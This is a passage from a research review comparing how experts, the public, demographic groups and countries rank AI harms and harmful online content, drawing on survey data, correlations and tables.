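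Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. The team rescaled the answers to run from −100 to +100. Answers to a fifth question, about risk to society, were so close to those on personal risk that the team dropped it.

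Brauner and colleagues' question about value, which asked whether a development would be positive or negative, is the closest to a question about severity, because participants were told to assume that the development happens. Experts and the public agreed more on value than on likelihood. Across the 71 scenarios, the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood. These are ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

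The 0.86 correlation overstates agreement about harms because the list mixes harms with benefits. Two groups would show a high correlation even if they agreed only that better health is good and social division is bad. The next table keeps 12 scenarios that describe a harm outright, ranked from worst to least bad by their unrounded averages.

| In 10 years, AI... | Value: experts | Value: public | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public |
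|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | −92 (1) | −66 (1) | 91 | 68 |
| destroys humanity | −81 (2) | −43 (5) | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans a threat | −78 (3) | −43 (6) | −47 | −12 |
| divides society | −78 (4) | −40 (7) | 44 | 42 |
| supervises our private life | −67 (5) | −51 (2) | 61 | 56 |
| prefers certain groups of people | −59 (6) | −33 (10) | 67 | 13 |
| escapes human control | −51 (7) | −46 (3) | −24 | 18 |
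| leads to personal loneliness | −48 (8) | −44 (4) | −22 | 26 |
| threatens my private future | −42 (9) | −26 (12) | −18 | −16 |
| makes society lazy | −27 (10) | −36 (8) | −4 | 27 |
| threatens my professional future | −9 (11) | −28 (11) | −28 | −18 |
| destroys many jobs | 3 (12) | −34 (9) | 57 | 46 |

The rank correlation for value is 0.63, close to the figure for Pew's seven concerns, but it depends on which cases are included. Adding two borderline cases, AI under the influence of an elite and AI that reduces our need for relationships, lowers it to 0.55.

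Both groups put criminal misuse first. The experts rated the destruction of humanity as far worse and far less likely than the public did. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative about this scenario, about social division and about AI seeing humans as a threat, but their published averages show that the experts were more negative about all three. The public's average of −43 for the end of humanity is oddly mild. Some panel members may have clicked through quickly or avoided the ends of the scale, which would pull all the public's averages toward the middle.

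The scenarios on which experts and the public differed most were mostly promised benefits. Their value ratings were furthest apart, by 60 points, for AI that acts according to moral concepts, which experts rated at +46 and the public at −14. Next came AI that makes society more sustainable (+67 against +8) and AI that decides on medical treatments (+39 against −15). On personal risk, the groups differed most over AI that helps us have better relationships, which the experts considered safe and the public considered risky. Among the 12 harms, value ratings differed most for social division and the destruction of humanity, which the experts rated as worse, and for lost jobs, which the public rated as worse.

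These expert averages are rough. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any one scenario, and an average from so few people could easily be off by 20 points. Each public average comes from about 230 people.

### The weight of risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit each count toward a person's overall judgment of AI. They averaged each participant's ratings over the 15 scenarios, then fitted the equation

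value = a + b × risk + c × benefit

separately for experts and the public. Here b shows how much value changes when risk rises by one point and benefit stays the same, and c does the same for benefit. In an appendix they repeated the calculation with scenarios in place of people, using each group's average ratings of the 71 scenarios.

| | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Benefit: experts | Benefit: public |
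|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing people | −0.195 | −0.361 | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| Comparing scenarios | −0.483 | −0.504 | 0.795 | 0.710 |

If two experts see equal benefit in AI but one sees 10 points more risk, the equation predicts that this expert will value AI about 2 points lower. For two members of the public, the predicted difference is 3.6 points. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk among the experts and about twice as much among the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does.

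But that result concerns differences between people. The second row concerns differences between scenarios, which matter more for a severity ordering. When comparing scenarios, experts and the public gave almost the same weight to risk. Experts gave somewhat more weight to benefit, but the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. The experts' more favorable view of AI therefore seems to come mainly from seeing more benefit and less risk in it, and less from giving risk a lower weight.

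### British and earlier American comparisons

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers using a list of possible harms from a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics. Both groups had the same top three concerns, which were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. More researchers worried about misinformation (77 percent) than about use of data without consent (65 percent), while the public's order was reversed (68 and 71 percent), according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, a summary of an article in *Nature*. Tech Brew (2025) puts concern about cybercrime among the researchers at 59 percent.

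After the top three, the lists diverge. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. This is surprising given the Pew results, in which the public worried much more than experts about human connection. But the British question was only whether AI *could* have each effect, so a researcher might choose "less social interaction" without worrying about it.

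The gap over benefits was far wider. Fewer than 1 percent of the researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely, since one sample was global and the other British, though they found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest. The two surveys were also about a year apart, at a time when chatbots were spreading quickly.

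*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021; shorter version 2022) reports similar results from before ChatGPT. It compares a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers in the autumn of 2019 with a 2018 survey of the US public. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems carefully, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very), so the ratings measure priority for action. Both groups' top five included data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of driverless vehicles. The researchers gave less importance than the public to unemployment, hiring bias and keeping AI aligned with human values, and slightly more to bias in criminal justice and failures of critical systems.

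The widest gap was over competition between the United States and China, which the public rated at 2.52 and the researchers at 1.77. Zhang and colleagues suggest the wording may explain the gap. Researchers may have thought the danger was real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would reduce it.

### Influential people and the public

The comparison in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* is looser, because only the public answered questions. The researchers read *Time* magazine's interviews with the 100 people it named most influential in AI in 2023 and sorted what they said into fears and hopes. They then asked 330 Americans to write down their own. Job loss was the most common theme in both groups, with 144 mentions from the public and 13 from the influential people. Among the influential people, privacy came next (12), then irresponsible use and the need for regulation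 (11). Growing global conflict (8) was also among their five main themes. Misinformation was among the public's main themes, but privacy and global conflict were not.

A company founder talking to a journalist about her work will bring up different things than she would in a survey about her fears, so a missing theme is only weak evidence that she isn't worried about it. The counts are also so small that one more mention of privacy would have tied it with jobs.

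The public also compared pairs of items drawn from 20 fears and 20 hopes that the influential people had expressed, and chose which item in each pair they wished society had spent money on. The fears they ranked highest were AI operating without human oversight, AI that can be used for violence, and AI destroying humanity, which came sixth of the 40 items. Bias in hiring came 30th, and the use of AI to develop new pathogens came 34th. The low rank for pathogens is hard to reconcile with the high rank for the destruction of humanity, but "novel pathogens" is a technical phrase, and some participants may not have connected it with a pandemic. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest severity score.

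The researchers compared the groups using a misalignment score. For each subgroup of influential people, it averages how far down the public's list their fears and hopes appear, giving more weight to those they mentioned more often. Suppose a subgroup mentioned one item three times and another once, and the public placed them 10 percent and 90 percent of the way down its list. The score is (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.3. Chance would produce a score of 0.5, and lower scores mean closer agreement. Influential people under 38 were closest to the public, and older ones were furthest away. Academics were closer than billionaires. Because the score mixes hopes with fears, it cannot show whether billionaires disagree with the public about which harms are worst or only about what AI is good for.

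### Less knowledge or more to lose

One explanation for these gaps, which critics call the deficit model, is that the public worries more because it knows less. Many AI researchers seem to accept it, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. The other explanation is that people outside the field value different things and would face different harms.

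Experts know more about AI than the public does. In the Pew surveys, 97 percent of the experts but only 28 percent of the public had heard a lot about AI chatbots. If that were the main cause of the gap, members of the public who know more should answer more like experts. The evidence that they do is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more, but also a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. In the small sample of *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, participants who understood AI better were more hopeful about it, but knowledge made little difference to which harms they named. Those with more and less knowledge named job loss equally often (22 each), and also bias (18 each).

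Experts also disagree among themselves. In the Pew survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36 percent of female experts. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same report, McClain and colleagues write that male and female experts also differed widely over data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, which were among the largest gaps. A simple lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain these differences, because the men and women met the same test of expertise, though they may work in different areas of AI.

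Job loss is the best test of why experts and the public disagree, because the gap is wide and the researchers asked about it in several ways. Part of the American gap is about likelihood, since 64 percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, against 39 percent of the experts. In Germany, though, the experts thought it slightly more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and the two groups rated the personal risk about the same (46 against 49). The German experts still gave the outcome a value of +3, while the public gave it −34, so the public's more negative rating did not come from overlooking some fact about whether jobs would disappear.

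The public may have lacked some other fact, or the experts may have been too hopeful. The German experts also thought it fairly likely that AI would create many jobs (+16), which the public doubted (−31), so the experts may have subtracted the new jobs from the lost ones. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares the public with AI practitioners, separates concerns that evidence can settle, such as the effect on employment, from subjective views that are harder to change. The value ratings for lost jobs could reflect either.

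Experts also expect better personal outcomes from AI than the public does. In the Pew surveys, 76 percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them more than harm them, but only 24 percent of the public did. Among the German participants, the public saw more personal risk (+15) than the experts did (−13) in the scenario where AI threatened their own careers. A cashier and a machine-learning professor could agree on how many jobs AI will eliminate but disagree about how bad that is, because only the cashier expects to lose a job.

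O'Donovan and colleagues reject the idea that the public disagrees with experts out of ignorance, which they say social research has shown to be flawed. They argue that people with a financial or political stake in a technology deserve skepticism when they assess its risks. They also cite work by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggesting that those closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. According to Brauner and colleagues, an earlier study of nanotechnology also found that differences between experts and laypeople reflected values as well as knowledge. In that 2007 study, Siegrist and colleagues compared 375 laypeople with 46 experts.

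These criticisms weaken the deficit model as a general account, but the public can still be wrong about particular facts. If the experts are right that AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity within ten years, the German public's higher estimate is wrong, regardless of who stands to gain from AI. Experts also don't simply ignore danger. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, AI scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI.

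### How the experts were recruited

Knowledge and personal stakes are hard to separate in these studies because the same people tend to have both. The researchers found their experts through conferences, publications and professional contacts. Such experts usually earn their living from AI, and people who think AI does more harm than good are less likely to enter the field. A gap between these experts and the public could come from what the experts know, what they believed before entering the field, or what they stand to gain.

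The gender mix of Pew's expert sample explains only a small part of the gap in optimism between experts and the public. Pew's breakdown by gender implies that about three in four of its experts were men, and male experts were more optimistic. If half had been women, the share of experts expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country would have fallen from 56 to about 50 percent, still far above the public's 17 percent.

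In the German study, the label "expert" is doubtful. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 respondents they kept, 51 described themselves as "well-informed" and 11 as having basic knowledge, so just over half did not call themselves experts. The median age was about 36 for the experts and 51 for the public. The experts answered in English and the public in German, and a word such as "risk" may not mean quite the same thing in both.

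Depending on how participants are recruited, a public sample can be more engaged with an issue than the experts it is compared with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, adapting a question from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. People who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years later. The gap of about 45 points is therefore not a good measure of how the public differs from experts.

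This problem is somewhat less likely to distort the order of concerns than their level. If conferences attract optimists who rate every harm 10 points lower, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if optimism lowers the ratings of some harms more than others, as it may for job loss. To test whether knowledge causes the gap, researchers could give a random half of a public sample the facts that experts rely on and see whether that half's answers move toward the experts' answers. To test the role of personal costs, they could compare experts who fear for their own jobs with equally knowledgeable colleagues who do not.

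## How people within one country differ

Groups within a country often put different AI harms first, which a national average can hide. In British and American surveys, women tend to be more worried than men but, where a comparison is possible, rank the harms in much the same order. The order can differ by ethnicity and may also differ by politics. The effects of age, education and income vary between surveys. Nearly all of this research measures concern, so a group may rank a harm higher because it expects to suffer that harm more often, not because it thinks the harm is worse.

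### Ethnicity in Britain

*How do people feel about AI?* reports on a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. National samples usually include too few people from ethnic minorities to analyze separately, so the team recruited extra respondents from these groups. The sample included 433 Asian and 198 Black people, and the team weighted the answers to match the UK population. Respondents gave their views on eight specific uses of AI.

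Among the public as a whole, 58 percent were concerned about robotic care assistants and 39 percent about police use of facial recognition. Asian respondents reversed that order, with 49 percent concerned about care robots and 52 percent about facial recognition. Their 3-point gap could be chance, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the 22-point difference between it and the public's 19-point gap in the other direction.

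Black respondents were more concerned than the public about facial recognition (57 percent) and about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits (71 percent, compared with 59 percent of the public). They may therefore be more concerned about AI overall, at least when the state uses it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute points to evidence that facial recognition disproportionately harms people of color, and that some systems have classified white men's faces more accurately than darker-skinned women's. A Black Londoner and a white Londoner could therefore agree on how bad a false arrest is but differ in how likely they think they are to experience one.

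Respondents also chose specific concerns about police facial recognition from a list, and could select as many as they liked. The number in brackets is each concern's rank within the group.

| Concern | Whole public | Black respondents | Asian respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police rely on it too heavily | 57% (1) | 66% (1) | 58% (3) |
| Third parties get personal information | 56% (2) | 59% (3) | 60% (2) |
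| Innocent people face accusations | 54% (3) | 62% (2) | 61% (1) |

False accusations came third for the public, second for Black respondents and first for Asian respondents. This change of order is much less certain than the one between care robots and facial recognition. The margin of error is about 7 points for Black respondents and 5 for Asian respondents, which is larger than most of the gaps within each column. The report's summary also gives slightly different figures for false accusations (66 and 62 percent), which would tie them with overreliance among Black respondents.

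After the team adjusted for age, sex, education, income and other factors, Asian respondents were still more likely than others to think that benefits outweighed concerns for most uses of AI, but not for facial recognition or predicting cancer risk. A group can thus be more positive about AI in general and more worried about one use of it. For Black respondents, the differences in this balance of benefit and concern were not statistically significant after adjustment.

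### Gender and race in American studies

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 US adults how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The survey ran in May 2024 on a commercial panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race.

| Possible outcome | Average concern |
|---|---|
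| Fake photos and audio influence an election | 5.34 |
| AI calls or messages trick people into giving up personal information | 5.26 |
| AI threatens the job you trained for | 4.56 |
| Young children prefer robots to people | 4.47 |
| Robots become conscious | 4.42 |
| Predictive policing leads to over-policing of some communities | 4.29 |
| An AI robot recommends your cancer treatment | 4.27 |
| Robots care for the elderly | 4.00 |

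On a combined score for all eight outcomes, women were 0.27 points more concerned than men with similar backgrounds and attitudes. That is about a fifth of the gap between the outcomes that caused the most and least concern. The score did not differ significantly between white and other respondents, and neither Republicans nor Democrats stood out.

Palm and colleagues published these group differences only for the combined score, which shows how concerned each group was overall but not how it ranked the harms. A group like the Asian respondents in the British survey, who were more concerned about policing and less concerned about robot carers, could still have a typical combined score.

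*What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025), a study of 400 college and university students, gives enough detail to compare the rankings of AI harms for men and women. The students read about an AI system that infers personal information about students, such as their personality or motivation. About half read that the system predicted who would drop out of a course, and the rest read that it chose whom to hire. They then rated their agreement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), that using each of six kinds of data would lead to each of 14 harms. The students judged whether a harm would occur, not how bad it would be, so these ratings are closer to likelihood than to severity.

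The gap between men and women was most consistent when the system used information about physical or cognitive impairments to predict dropouts. Women agreed more strongly than men that each of the 14 harms would follow, by 0.54 points on average. But the two orders were almost the same. Both groups put biased decisions first, and the largest difference was over false inferences about the student, which ranked 13th among men and 9th among women. The squared rank differences add up to 38, so the rank correlation is

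ρ = 1 − (6 × 38) / (14 × 195) = 0.92.

Here gender affected people's level of concern far more than the order of their concerns. In the hiring scenario, though, men and women did not differ significantly in their level of concern. In the British survey, men were more likely than women to think that benefits outweighed concerns for nearly all eight uses of AI, which also suggests a general difference in outlook.

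Race had a less uniform effect among the students. When the system used data on impairments to predict dropouts, white students expected more stereotyping than non-white students did (0.97 against 0.51). Non-white students were more likely to think that data on motivation would be unreliable (0.20 against −0.26). Gajavalli and colleagues suggest that the second result reflects a history of people labeling non-white students as lazy. The evidence is weak because none of these racial differences would pass a strict correction for testing 14 harms. For personality data in hiring, the study's text also contradicts its averages on which group was more worried.

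### Politics in the United States

By September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats did so, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

The political gap is recent for at least one harm, AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. The timing may help explain why Palm and colleagues found no party difference in 2024, though their list did not include the end of humanity. Liberals may still rank harms in the same order as before, because their other worries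 may have grown just as much.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026. In the poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but they disagreed more about minimizing environmental harm and about competition with other countries.

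The gap between the parties varies by priority, so environmental harm may rank higher for one party than for the other. If Democrats simply worried more about everything, the gap would be similar for each priority. But people's priorities for government also depend on what they think governments should do. A voter who dislikes environmental regulation might rate environmental harm as a low priority even if she considers it serious.

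### Age, education and income

The effect of age varies. In the British survey, people aged 65 and over were more likely than younger people to think that concerns outweighed benefits for chatbots and driverless cars. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026) reports that in the United States, younger adults are more likely than older groups to expect AI to have a negative impact on society and on themselves. But the difference in general mood is small. ThePrint's *Young Americans see more risk than reward in AI* (2026) reports that Pew found 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 percent of all adults.

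The British and American results for education and income also differ. British graduates were less likely than non-graduates to think that benefits outweighed concerns for most uses of AI, whereas more educated Americans in the study by Palm and colleagues took a more favorable view of the balance. People on low incomes in Britain saw less net benefit in most uses than otherwise similar people with higher incomes. In the American study, people with higher incomes were slightly more concerned.

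People can be less concerned about an AI tool without viewing it more favorably. In Britain, 38 percent of people with few digital skills were concerned about general-purpose chatbots, compared with 47 percent of the public. But only 41 percent of this group thought them beneficial, compared with 63 percent of the public. Many may have had no strong opinion about a tool they did not use. People on low incomes were also somewhat less concerned about chatbots than the public, at 42 percent.

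In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) likewise concluded that the effects of personal characteristics on attitudes to AI depend on the social context and the type of AI. General statements such as "older people fear AI more" are therefore unreliable, and they are even weaker evidence of which harms older people would put first.

### Whether catastrophe headlines change the order

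Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. If they are right, a few news stories about extinction could make people rank those harms lower. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

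One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

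The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines raised or lowered average ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
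| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised it slightly. Only the May experiment, in which concern fell by 0.42 points, fits the hypothesis that the headlines distract people from immediate harms. That drop narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June result is compatible with a drop of at most about 0.2 points, although that sample included no Britons.

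That one drop matters because the question about impact comes closest to measuring severity. The June participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact but clearly apart on likelihood, so a small shift could change their order by impact, but it would take a larger shift to change their order by likelihood. The experiments therefore give good evidence that the order by likelihood is stable, and weaker evidence about the order by severity.

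They also tested only a brief exposure, in which participants read five headlines once. Most participants, including those in the control group, had probably seen similar stories before. A rating scale also lets people become more concerned about everything at once, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited budgets.

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The overview also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

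Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy, communications and policy organizations, report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. They also report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

### How the list of questions shapes the ranking

Respondents cannot rank a harm first if the pollster did not list it, as two American polls published eight days apart in the autumn of 2026 illustrate. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

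Taken alone, the Quinnipiac results suggest that Americans fear malicious use most, while the AP-NORC results suggest job loss and loss of control. The five priorities that Labow describes include neither malicious use nor human survival, although human control is related to both. One poll measured concern and the other measured priorities for government, so both results can be accurate, but they cannot be combined into one ranking.

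Job loss also ranked differently in two 2024 surveys. It came third of eight in the May survey by Palm and colleagues, but sixth of seven in Pew's August survey. The May list included conscious robots and robot carers, which worried people less than losing a job did. It also described job loss personally, as a threat to a satisfying job "you" had trained for. Deception and the misuse of personal information came near the top in both surveys, so their rank seems to depend less on the list.

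In the British survey, each use of AI had its own list of concerns. Between 41 and 54 percent chose job cuts on the seven lists that included them, but the list for cancer scans did not include the loss of radiologists' jobs. Environmental harm was an option only for chatbots, where 26 percent chose it.

Wording also mattered. Between 12 and 26 percent selected options that mentioned discrimination, but 50 percent selected the statement that chatbots could "be biased because of the data" used to train them. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the technologies. But for welfare, loans and policing, the option was that AI would be more likely than human staff to discriminate. Only 14 percent chose this option for welfare, while 39 percent thought AI would be less likely than welfare officers to discriminate. People who considered discrimination a terrible harm but expected officials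 to discriminate just as much had no reason to select the option.

Open questions don't limit people to a list, but they favor the harms that come to mind first, because recognizing a harm on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted. This may be why job loss ranked first among the fears that Americans wrote down for *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, but not when they chose between ready-made items. The researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues showed a similar contrast over privacy.

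## How orderings differ between countries

Countries agree fairly well on the broad order of harms, though more about the worst and mildest harms than about those in between. They differ in how severely they rate harms overall. The most detailed evidence is about harmful online content rather than AI. International surveys of AI harms mostly measure how concerned people are, and few publish enough detail to compare whole orderings.

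### Eight countries and 66 kinds of online content

Jiang and colleagues surveyed just over 200 Facebook users in each of eight countries: Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant saw a random 33 of the 66 kinds of content, so about 100 people in each country judged each kind. In one example, participants imagined a post calling people from a certain country insects. They named a fine for the person who posted it, which measured deserved punishment, and a sum that Facebook should spend to remove it, which measured urgency.

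To make these sums comparable, the team capped the highest answers and rescaled each participant's answers with the formula

rescaled answer = 550,000 × (x − min) / (max − min)

where x is the original answer, and min and max are that participant's own lowest and highest answers. The figure of 550,000 is the median of the participants' highest answers. Suppose someone in the United States names fines of $0, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They become 0, 5,500, 55,000 and 550,000. Someone in India who names the same four numbers in rupees gets the same scores, although her fines are worth far less.

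The formula preserves the order of each person's answers and the relative distances between them, but it can magnify small differences. A participant who names fines of $1,000, $1,050 and $1,100 for three posts gets scores of 0, 275,000 and 550,000, even though the fines are almost the same.

For each country, the team averaged the rescaled fines and removal sums for each kind of content, then ranked the 66 averages. The table shows how closely the rankings matched.

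| Country | Closest match | Most distant match | Average correlation with the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | India (0.89) | Vietnam (0.76) | 0.82 |
| India | Philippines (0.89) | Brazil (0.70) | 0.78 |
| United States | Brazil (0.88) | Vietnam (0.65) | 0.76 |
| Turkey | Philippines (0.79) | Egypt (0.67) | 0.75 |
| Brazil | United States (0.88) | Egypt (0.66) | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | Vietnam (0.81) | Brazil (0.68) | 0.75 |
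| Vietnam | Indonesia (0.81) | Egypt (0.63) | 0.73 |
| Egypt | India (0.82) | Vietnam (0.63) | 0.72 |

The 28 correlations range from 0.63 to 0.89 and average 0.76. Two unrelated lists of 66 items would rarely reach 0.25. The American ranking matched the others about as well as the average country's did.

Countries still ranked some individual items very differently. The largest gap between two countries was 45 of 66 places, both for posts that sexualize minors and for depictions of self-injury. The largest gap was 43 places for marijuana sales and 39 for voter fraud. For 18 of the 66 kinds of content, the gap was at least 33 places, so one country put the item in the top half of its list and another in the bottom half.

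Jiang and colleagues also sorted the 66 kinds into nine topics. The table shows the median rank of the items in each topic, where 1 is the most severe.

| Topic | All participants | Country that ranked it most severe | Country that ranked it least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | 10 | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Financial harm, including privacy violations | 15.5 | Vietnam (15) | Egypt (22) |
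| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 23 | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
| Self-harm | 28.5 | Indonesia (23.5) | Vietnam (40.5) |
| Violence | 31 | United States (23) | Philippines (46) |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | 31.5 | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Sexual content | 36 | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Other harm to a target, such as theft | 43 | Vietnam (32) | United States (46.5) |
| Platform abuse and spam | 60.5 | Indonesia and Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt and Turkey (61.5) |

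Fraud and privacy violations, which also appear on most lists of AI harms, belong to a topic that ranked high everywhere. Its median rank varied by only 7 places between countries, compared with 27 for mass-scale harm.

### Why high correlations leave room for disagreement

Jiang and colleagues write that there was "a lot more disagreement than agreement" between countries, which is compatible with the average correlation of 0.76. If these are Spearman correlations, a value of 0.76 over 66 items means that a typical item is about 13 places apart in two countries' lists, compared with about 27 places for unrelated lists. The correlation is high largely because every country rates child exploitation as much worse than clickbait, so it is weaker evidence that two countries agree on items such as marijuana sales.

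The team's purpose also matters. Facebook applied one set of rules worldwide, and its moderators had to decide what to do about each kind of content. For them, a gap of 43 places on one item is a practical problem even if the rest of the list matches. The correlations are more useful for judging whether countries broadly agree on which harms are worst.

The eight countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the list. Clickbait-like "engagement abuse" came last in six countries and second to last in the other two. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because an item can only finish near the top or bottom of the combined list if most countries put it there, but it can finish in the middle if some countries rank it high and others rank it low. Even so, the countries could have disagreed about which items belonged at either end.

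Sampling error probably exaggerates the disagreement in the middle of the rankings. Each average comes from about 100 people, and the largest gap is between the two most extreme of eight countries. On the curve the team fitted to India's results, a change of only about 16 percent in an item's average moves it ten places, and chance could produce a change of that size. Chance also lowers the correlations between countries. If two new samples from the same country correlated at 0.9, a measured correlation of 0.76 would correspond to a true one of about 0.76 / 0.9 = 0.84. The actual correlation between repeated samples is unknown.

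The differences between countries don't follow an obvious regional pattern. Jiang and colleagues divided the eight countries into five groups by similarity, pairing Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, and Vietnam with Indonesia, and putting Egypt and Turkey each in a group of its own. But the groups are loose. Vietnam and Indonesia matched slightly less well (0.81) than two pairs from different groups: the United States and the Philippines (0.84), and India and Egypt (0.82).

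Rankings also hide how far apart the harms are. In all eight countries, the scores rose faster and faster toward the top of the list, and the team described this with the curve

severity = A × e^(kx)

where x is the item's place counted from the mildest, A sets the starting point and k sets how fast severity grows. With k = 0.029 for the United States, the curve rises about 6.6-fold from the mildest item to the worst, so it underestimates the actual gap, which was almost 15-fold. With k = 0.015 for India, it rises only about 2.7-fold. Indian participants may have seen smaller differences between the harms. But if they disagreed more with each other, or answered more carelessly, averaging would flatten the curve in the same way.

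### Harassment and family reputation in 14 countries

Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues, in *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts* (2023), studied fewer harms but asked how each would affect the victim. They surveyed 3,993 people in 14 places, counting several Caribbean countries as one. Participants imagined that someone had shared sexual photos of them without permission, spread malicious rumors about them, sent them malicious messages from fake accounts, or insulted them. For each case, they rated how concerned they would be about their psychological well-being, personal safety and family reputation from 1 to 5, and how definitely they would call it sexual harassment.

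Across all countries, sexual photos had the highest average (4.20), followed by rumors (3.42), malicious messages (3.20) and insults (2.93). Country averages ranged from 2.79 in the United States and 2.80 in Russia to 3.86 in India and 3.98 in Colombia.

A list of harms written in the United States might leave out damage to family reputation. Schoenebeck and colleagues included it because it is a prominent concern in many cultures, and found that insults and rumors seemed more harmful outside the United States, especially to a family's reputation. The median score for this harm was 4.09 in India, 4.02 in Colombia and 2.73 in the United States. The gaps were similar for personal safety, which scored 4.01 in India, 4.24 in Colombia and 2.69 in the United States. Colombians scored safety above family reputation, while Indians and Americans both scored family reputation very slightly higher,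 so Indians and Americans differ mostly in how severe they consider the two harms.

One result does suggest that the order differs between countries. Americans rated most combinations of harassment and harm lower than participants in most countries did, but they were more likely than people in some countries to describe the sharing of sexual photos as sexual harassment. A general American tendency to give low ratings cannot explain that exception.

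Country predicted the ratings better than gender, trust or any other characteristic the team measured. But no characteristic explained more than about 18 percent of the variation in any of the 16 combinations of harassment and harm. Most of the variation was therefore between people in the same country, so nationality only roughly predicts a person's answers.

### Germany and China on AI scenarios

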